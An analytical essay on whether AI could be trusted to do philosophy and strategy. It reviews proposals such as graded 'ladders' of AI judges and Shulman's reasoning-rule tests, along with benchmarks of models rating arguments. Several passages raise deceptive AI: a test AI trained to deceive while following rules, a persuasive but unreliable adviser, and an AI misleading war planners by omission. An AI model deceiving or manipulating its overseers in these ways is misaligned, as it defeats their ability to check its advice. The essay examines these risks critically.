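The main optimistic case comes from *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, eventually create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. This estimate doesn't account for whether people would build such an AI if they could. If there were an even chance that they would, the overall chance would be 30 percent. Bentham's Bulldog also makes the weaker claim that AIs that miss the right answers will probably still come closer to them than humans do.

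One reason for optimism is that philosophers seldom need experiments, so AI could make progress in philosophy without waiting for laboratory results. Another is that a world with superintelligence would have an enormous amount of AI labor to design better methods, although Bentham's Bulldog admits that designing them might require the ability they are supposed to provide.

The most interesting reason to think AI could be trusted on these questions is that people already seem to know things they can't check. They know that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with fossils and false memories in place. Philosophers have also rejected some theories that serious people once held, such as logical positivism, which treated most statements as meaningless unless someone could verify them. An AI could presumably copy whatever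 allows humans to know these things.

A reader on Forethought's site objects that stars beyond the visible universe are a poor example of knowledge through pure thought. Physicists believe in them because observations support a theory in which the edge of the visible universe is not special. The reader is right about the stars, and this limits what the example can show. People can trust a claim about stars they can't observe because it follows from a theory that has passed many checks elsewhere, but moral philosophers have no theory with a comparable record.

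The hypothesis that the universe began five minutes ago is a better example, since every observation would be the same whether or not it were true, but hardly anyone disputes that it is false. Crucial considerations are usually disputed. Bentham's Bulldog offers a harder example of human knowledge, an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but this probability puzzle still divides philosophers, and those who prefer the other answer would consider his example a mistake.

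In the post's least ambitious scenario, AI develops no new kind of insight but becomes somewhat better than the best human philosophers at finding objections and stating claims precisely. Bentham's Bulldog places present models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, so this would not require a large improvement. Such AIs would probably still disagree about the hardest questions, as philosophers do, and most of the future's possible value might be lost, but they would make level-headed decisions.

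### Competence by default

AI might become good at philosophy without any special effort. Developers are trying to build general intelligence, which may include the reasoning that philosophy requires. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to evolution, which favored a general ability to reason that people later used for philosophy, even though solving puzzles in decision theory did not help their ancestors have more children.

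The comparison relies on a single species, and anyone who says evolution succeeded must already have a view about which philosophical beliefs are true. Human reason also produced scholarly defenses of slavery and the divine right of kings. People took centuries to reject them, and an AI that acted on such a belief might not leave time to correct it.

A more serious objection, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that reflection may only make beliefs more coherent. Suppose an AI starts out almost certain that only humans matter, but also believes that torturing dogs is wrong. It could resolve the tension by deciding that cruelty to dogs is wrong only because it makes people callous. Its beliefs would then be consistent but, if animals do matter, no closer to the truth. An AI that started out more certain that torturing dogs is wrong might instead have given up the belief that only humans matter. Both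 would have reasoned competently, but from different starting points. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that the intuitions that make an AI superintelligent on checkable questions will also serve it well on uncheckable ones, but is unsure.

The AI safety researcher Davidad is more confident. In *Dialogue*, an online conversation about whether AI naturally discovers the concept of goodness, Davidad claims that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. Davidad had previously taken programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, as strong evidence that an AI can have strategic ability without moral ability.

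A model that had absorbed the most respectable moral opinions in its training text would behave in much the same way. The two explanations predict different answers only where those opinions are wrong, and people who share them would score the better answer as a mistake.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an escalating ladder (unrelated to Bostrom's deliberation ladders). Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to make AIs slightly better at reasoning than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. At each stage, the graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion, unless the conclusion was so absurd that something must have gone wrong.

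The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit is doing excellent philosophy, although they could not have written *Reasons and Persons*. One reader of the post doubts that people can do this in general. They often can in mathematics, where following a proof usually takes less skill than finding it. But a philosophy paper can be rigorous and original and still overlook the argument that matters most, and a grader who has also missed that argument will give the paper a high mark.

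Two calculations, neither of them from the post, show how the ladder could fail even if recognition is easier at first. Suppose human philosophers can recognize work up to 10 points better than their own on some scale, so the first AIs gain 10 points. If the margin halves with each generation, the total gain is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20.

Suppose the first round puts the AIs 10 points above the humans, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The AIs would never get more than 20 points above the humans. If each gain were only a tenth smaller than the last, the limit would be 100 points. An AI that needed to be 50 points better than humans to answer some question would never get there in the first case, and would need seven rounds in the second. Nobody knows how quickly the gains would shrink.

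The other danger is that the standard itself changes. Suppose each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on its idea of good philosophy intact. The chance that the idea survives ten rounds is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

and after twenty rounds it is about 36 percent. For a 90 percent chance over ten rounds, each round would need to be about 99 percent reliable. Later generations might not notice a change, because they would be judging by the altered standard. Human philosophers could keep grading a sample from every generation, but only as long as they could follow the work, and the purpose of the ladder is to go beyond that point.

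*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that, in experiments, AI reviewers accepted 78 percent of AI-written research papers and 49 percent of human-written ones. In direct comparisons, the AI-written paper won 66 percent of the time and the human-written paper 26 percent. Earlier research found that language models tend to prefer their own answers, which could explain the gap, though the AI-written papers could in principle have been better. If AI graders favor writing that sounds like AI, each round of the ladder could reinforce that style without improving ability.

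Training may help with the first step. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on expert ratings of philosophical critiques. After training, the model agreed more closely with the experts about critiques it had not seen. Most of the improvement came from spotting weak critiques, many of them written by models. Rewording the critiques did not remove the gain, so the model had not just learned to recognize a style. A judge like this could filter out bad philosophy, but the ladder needs judges that can recognize philosophy better than their own.

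### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman would use questions whose answers can be checked to choose a way of reasoning, then apply it to questions whose answers can't. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, and describes a version in which developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions," or rules for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories. Developers would see which AI did best in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask it about morality.

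In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman himself puts more emphasis on the rules. He starts from constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which developers write principles in ordinary language and train an AI to follow them. These principles could include asking whether an argument would still seem good if the political sides were reversed, and stating a hypothesis before looking at the data. He says that perhaps half of the studies in leading scientific journals hold up when others repeat them, but that studies do much better when the journal commits to publishing them before anyone knows the results.

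Researchers could measure how each rule affects an AI's performance on questions with known answers. They would choose the smallest and simplest set they could, because a very long set could contain the answers somebody wanted. They would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules would expose the deception. They could also try the rules on hard historical cases, such as whether an AI with only the data of 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Shulman expects this to be better, and probably much better, than the way people now approach the most difficult topics. That is a weaker claim than saying it will find the correct moral theory.

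The plan is strongest where a moral dispute contains mistakes that anyone can check. Shulman mentions people who argued that women should be barred from a profession because women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, a ban would have been pointless. An AI with good general rules of reasoning could expose the flaw in such an argument without a complete theory of justice.

Testing AIs on questions with checkable answers is least useful when their ways of reasoning differ only on questions that can't be checked. An AI that gives weight to animal suffering and one that doesn't could make identical forecasts about elections, chemical reactions and the price of wheat. They would then tie, and the developers would not learn which one to believe about factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that getting morality right may depend on having the right initial intuitions. The hope is that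 superintelligent AIs would at least lack some human biases, such as our inability to picture the difference between large numbers of victims.

There may also be too few historical tests. An AI can practice on millions of games of Go, Shulman points out, but the world has only one history, and its big events are connected. An AI that learns the right answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible. With few independent tests, luck can look like skill. Suppose researchers try 1,000 sets of rules on ten yes-or-no questions, and every set is really just guessing. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is

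1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62.

Shulman's preference for small, simple sets helps here too, because there are fewer of them to try.

Another reader on Forethought's site argues that developers should not assume that what works in science will work in philosophy, but should consider how the fields differ and whether an AI's rules seem plausible in their own right. Bentham's Bulldog replied that developers could also test the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident. The reader answered that this avoids the question of how to decide which philosophical answers are right. The reader seems correct, which means that Shulman's plan has to start from human philosophical judgment, even though it can improve on it.

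### What agreement between AIs would show

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these methods and trusting the AIs where they agree. Shulman hopes for something similar in politics. Religions have incompatible creation stories, yet scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. If rival parties each trained an AI to make accurate predictions, the AIs might also agree, which would give voters a good reason to believe them.

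How much this agreement would show depends on whether the AIs could all have made the same mistake. Suppose five AIs are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that both answers to some question seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the probability that they are right is

0.7^5 / (0.7^5 + 0.3^5) ≈ 0.986.

If all five took their answer from the same books, it is still only 70 percent.

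Agreement among geologists is good evidence that they are right because studying the rocks could have proved them wrong. AI companies train their models on much of the same human writing, so the models may agree about ethics because the writers did. It would be stronger evidence if an AI trained only on texts from a society that accepted slavery concluded that slavery was wrong. This test would be hard to run well, because there may be too little old text to train a capable model, and some of the writers may already have doubted that slavery was acceptable.

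### How well current models judge arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, which doesn't require known answers. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated, among other things, whether each critique was correct, how clear it was, and how successfully it attacked the text. Nguyen, who judged the 2024 competition, is a co-author.

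One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought." Three experts gave this critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05 out of 1, because the first premise only reports what Dahlia believes, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave almost full marks to another critique, which says that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

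The best model, GPT-5, differed from the main expert's ratings by 0.208 on a weighted average of the scores. A second expert who rated the same 209 critiques differed from her by 0.139. More capable models generally did better, which somewhat supports competence by default. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made its ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. If they are right, this is evidence against the transfer that Shulman's plan requires, though the models are now more than a year old and the researchers used a simple prompt.

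The human ratings are also relevant to the escalating ladder because they support the idea that people can grade reasoning without first settling the answer. After several experts rated the same 52 critiques and discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours, only three large disagreements remained. The experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. However, the group was small, and one person rated nearly everything. Critiques from models are also more often weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could exploit these stylistic differences.

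The dataset has since grown. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists a version from Redwood Research with 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. This version contributes to a public index of conceptual reasoning, along with a set of 407 decision theory questions that Anthropic describes, many of them about agents who face copies of themselves. A separate set of 130 questions measures which decision theory a model favors. Separating the two sets is sensible because a model can correctly work out what each theory recommends and still adopt the wrong one.

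### Listing considerations and winning arguments

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models can find considerations. It uses a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote ordinary answers to 100 of these dilemmas, the three leading models scored between 68 and 72 percent. When the same models wrote their own lists, they captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison, 11 models and the philosophers each listed points the other had missed, and the models listed 2.26 times as many of them.

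These results show that a model may be able to produce much more than it includes in an ordinary answer. They are weaker evidence of deep moral insight. Some very small models covered 81 to 86 percent of the philosophers' points, so the task may mostly require familiarity with common moral concerns. AI judges also did much of the scoring. GPT-5.4 helped identify which points were unique to one side, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1. A point that one philosopher left off a list may be familiar to every other philosopher. A crucial consideration has to change the decision, and a longer list might make such a consideration harder to notice.

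Other experiments measure how well AI argues about known questions. In one, sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions about contract law, then compared human and AI answers without knowing who had written them (University of Copenhagen, 2026). They preferred the AI's answer in about 75 percent of 2,918 comparisons. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1, won 51.2 percent of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Winning a debate is weaker evidence of a sound answer than the preference of law professors who can judge the answer itself, because a skilled debater can win for either side.

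Philosophers' impressions of AI-written papers are mixed. In comments on *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Graham Harman writes that the papers he suspects AI wrote usually have faults that would lead him to reject them anyway. He describes a recent submission in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. But referees notice AI mainly when the writing is bad, so his experience is weak evidence about the best AI-written papers. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think differently from, and better than, language models.

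None of these studies tests whether AI can discover an argument that overturns a priority. Researchers could adapt Shulman's historical method to test this by training a model only on texts from before 2003, giving it the case for colonizing space as fast as possible, and checking whether it concludes that safety matters more than speed. Success would show that AI can find the kind of argument that people later accept, but not that it would find arguments that people still fail to appreciate.

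*AI philosophy competition* announces $11,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for creative methodologies, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The competition may produce more evidence about AI philosophy. One commenter wonders whether the winning methods will improve AIs' philosophical ability in general or just fix faults that AI companies would probably have fixed anyway.

### Strategic judgment

The evidence on strategy is thinner. Csaszar and colleagues summarize a study in which machine learning models predicted the stock market's reaction to company acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. The researchers had many past acquisitions to train the models on and a clear result to predict. In another study, people analyzed a strategic problem with or without a language model. Using the model made their picture of the problem broader but shallower and did not improve their foresight.

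*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr 2026), a chapter by a RAND researcher, considers a future where governments rely on AI to compete with one another. Mazarr gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios, let them respond to each other's moves, and discussed the results with them. The exchanges suggested a world where AI agents make dozens of moves a day, looking for small advantages. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led toward conflict.

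Mazarr calls this evidence "admittedly anecdotal," since he tried only a few models and scenarios. Without a comparison group of human officials, it can't show that AI is more reckless than people. But the failure he describes resembles the plan Cotton-Barratt describes, in which clever steps defeat the plan's purpose. The wise move might be to ask whether the contest was worth continuing.

### AI intellectuals

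Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, thinks people are too pessimistic about AI's ability to do intellectual work. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, he argues that developers could use existing technology to build AI that does the work of think-tank researchers, management consultants and public intellectuals. Many of the writers whom effective altruists trust most rely on public information and careful analysis, and he thinks AI can learn to work the same way.

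Gooen argues that it is possible to verify strategic thinking. AI has improved at writing clear and elegant code, although no automatic test fully measures elegance. Developers could ask an AI to predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, or test it in complex strategy games. They could also check its arguments for consistency and demand detailed reasons for surprising claims. Gooen would like people to record an AI's advice now and have the most trusted AI grade it ten years later.

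These checks would catch many bad advisers, but most of the checks don't work in the hardest cases. An AI could predict experts' conclusions perfectly and still repeat an error they all share. A grader ten years later would know what had happened, which helps with predictions, but it would have the same difficulty with moral questions as the AI it was grading.

Gooen asks readers to imagine an AI that is more honest than the best human intellectuals and about twice as good at their work. He argues that people already defer to biased and fallible intellectuals, so replacing them with this AI would be an improvement, and it could then advise on whether to build something stronger. He recommends increasing its abilities gradually, because an AI a hundred times better might not be safe. This is a good argument for using such an AI if people have one, but it assumes they can distinguish it from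 an AI that is twice as persuasive and no more reliable.

He also thinks complaints about "losing control" are often just about words, since people happily leave their computers and refrigerators to engineers. But people notice when a refrigerator stops cooling, while a government that followed bad advice about digital minds might never find out that the advice was bad.

### The risks of deferring

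If developers reward AI for answers that people find convincing, they may get answers that are persuasive whether or not they are true. Scott Alexander could stop trusting clever theories about ancient history because archaeologists were available to judge them. If people come to regard AI as the expert on philosophy, they will have no comparable expert to check its answers. A long argument can also contain a flaw that no judge finds, and Cooper and colleagues think this problem may be even more relevant in philosophy than elsewhere.

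Uniform advice is dangerous because it can lead everyone to make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 governments face the same decision, and each has a human adviser with an independent 20 percent chance of being badly wrong. About 20 governments will make the mistake, and the others can learn from it. If they all consult one AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the average number of mistakes falls to 10, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 100 governments make the mistake. With independent advisers, the chance that even half of them do is practically zero, so a civilization trying to avoid permanent errors could be safer with those advisers even though each is less accurate than the AI.

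The result is different when one government's mistake is enough to harm everyone, as releasing a dangerous virus might. With 100 independent advisers, at least one would almost certainly get the decision wrong, while a single AI would get it wrong only 10 percent of the time. Variety is therefore most valuable when people can compare results before anyone does something irreversible.

People may also lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Mazarr mentions evidence of "cognitive surrender," in which people hand difficult judgments over to AI because thinking is tiring and the outcome is uncertain. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, argues that philosophers may gain something valuable from working out a truth, alone or with others, that they would miss if AI did it for them. The loss would also be practical, since the escalating ladder needs good human philosophers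 for its first round and Shulman's plan needs people who can judge whether a rule of reasoning is plausible. If students stop learning to do philosophy because AI does it faster, fewer people will be able to tell whether the AI is doing it well.

Shulman points out that even an untrusted AI can be useful, because following an argument is often easier than finding it. A country with weaker AI could use it to cross-examine a stronger AI. People also need much less trust in an AI that suggests things to investigate than in one that tells them what to do. In October 1962, for example, an AI that warned American planners about tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba would have been valuable even if nobody trusted it, because the planners could have looked for more evidence before deciding whether to invade.

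This approach works less well for a purely moral argument, where there may be no further evidence. People could still discuss the argument, ask rival AIs for objections, and delay any irreversible step while they disagree. They would also need to remember that an adviser can mislead them by omission. An AI trying to make the invasion go ahead could have given the planners ten true and interesting warnings without mentioning nuclear weapons.
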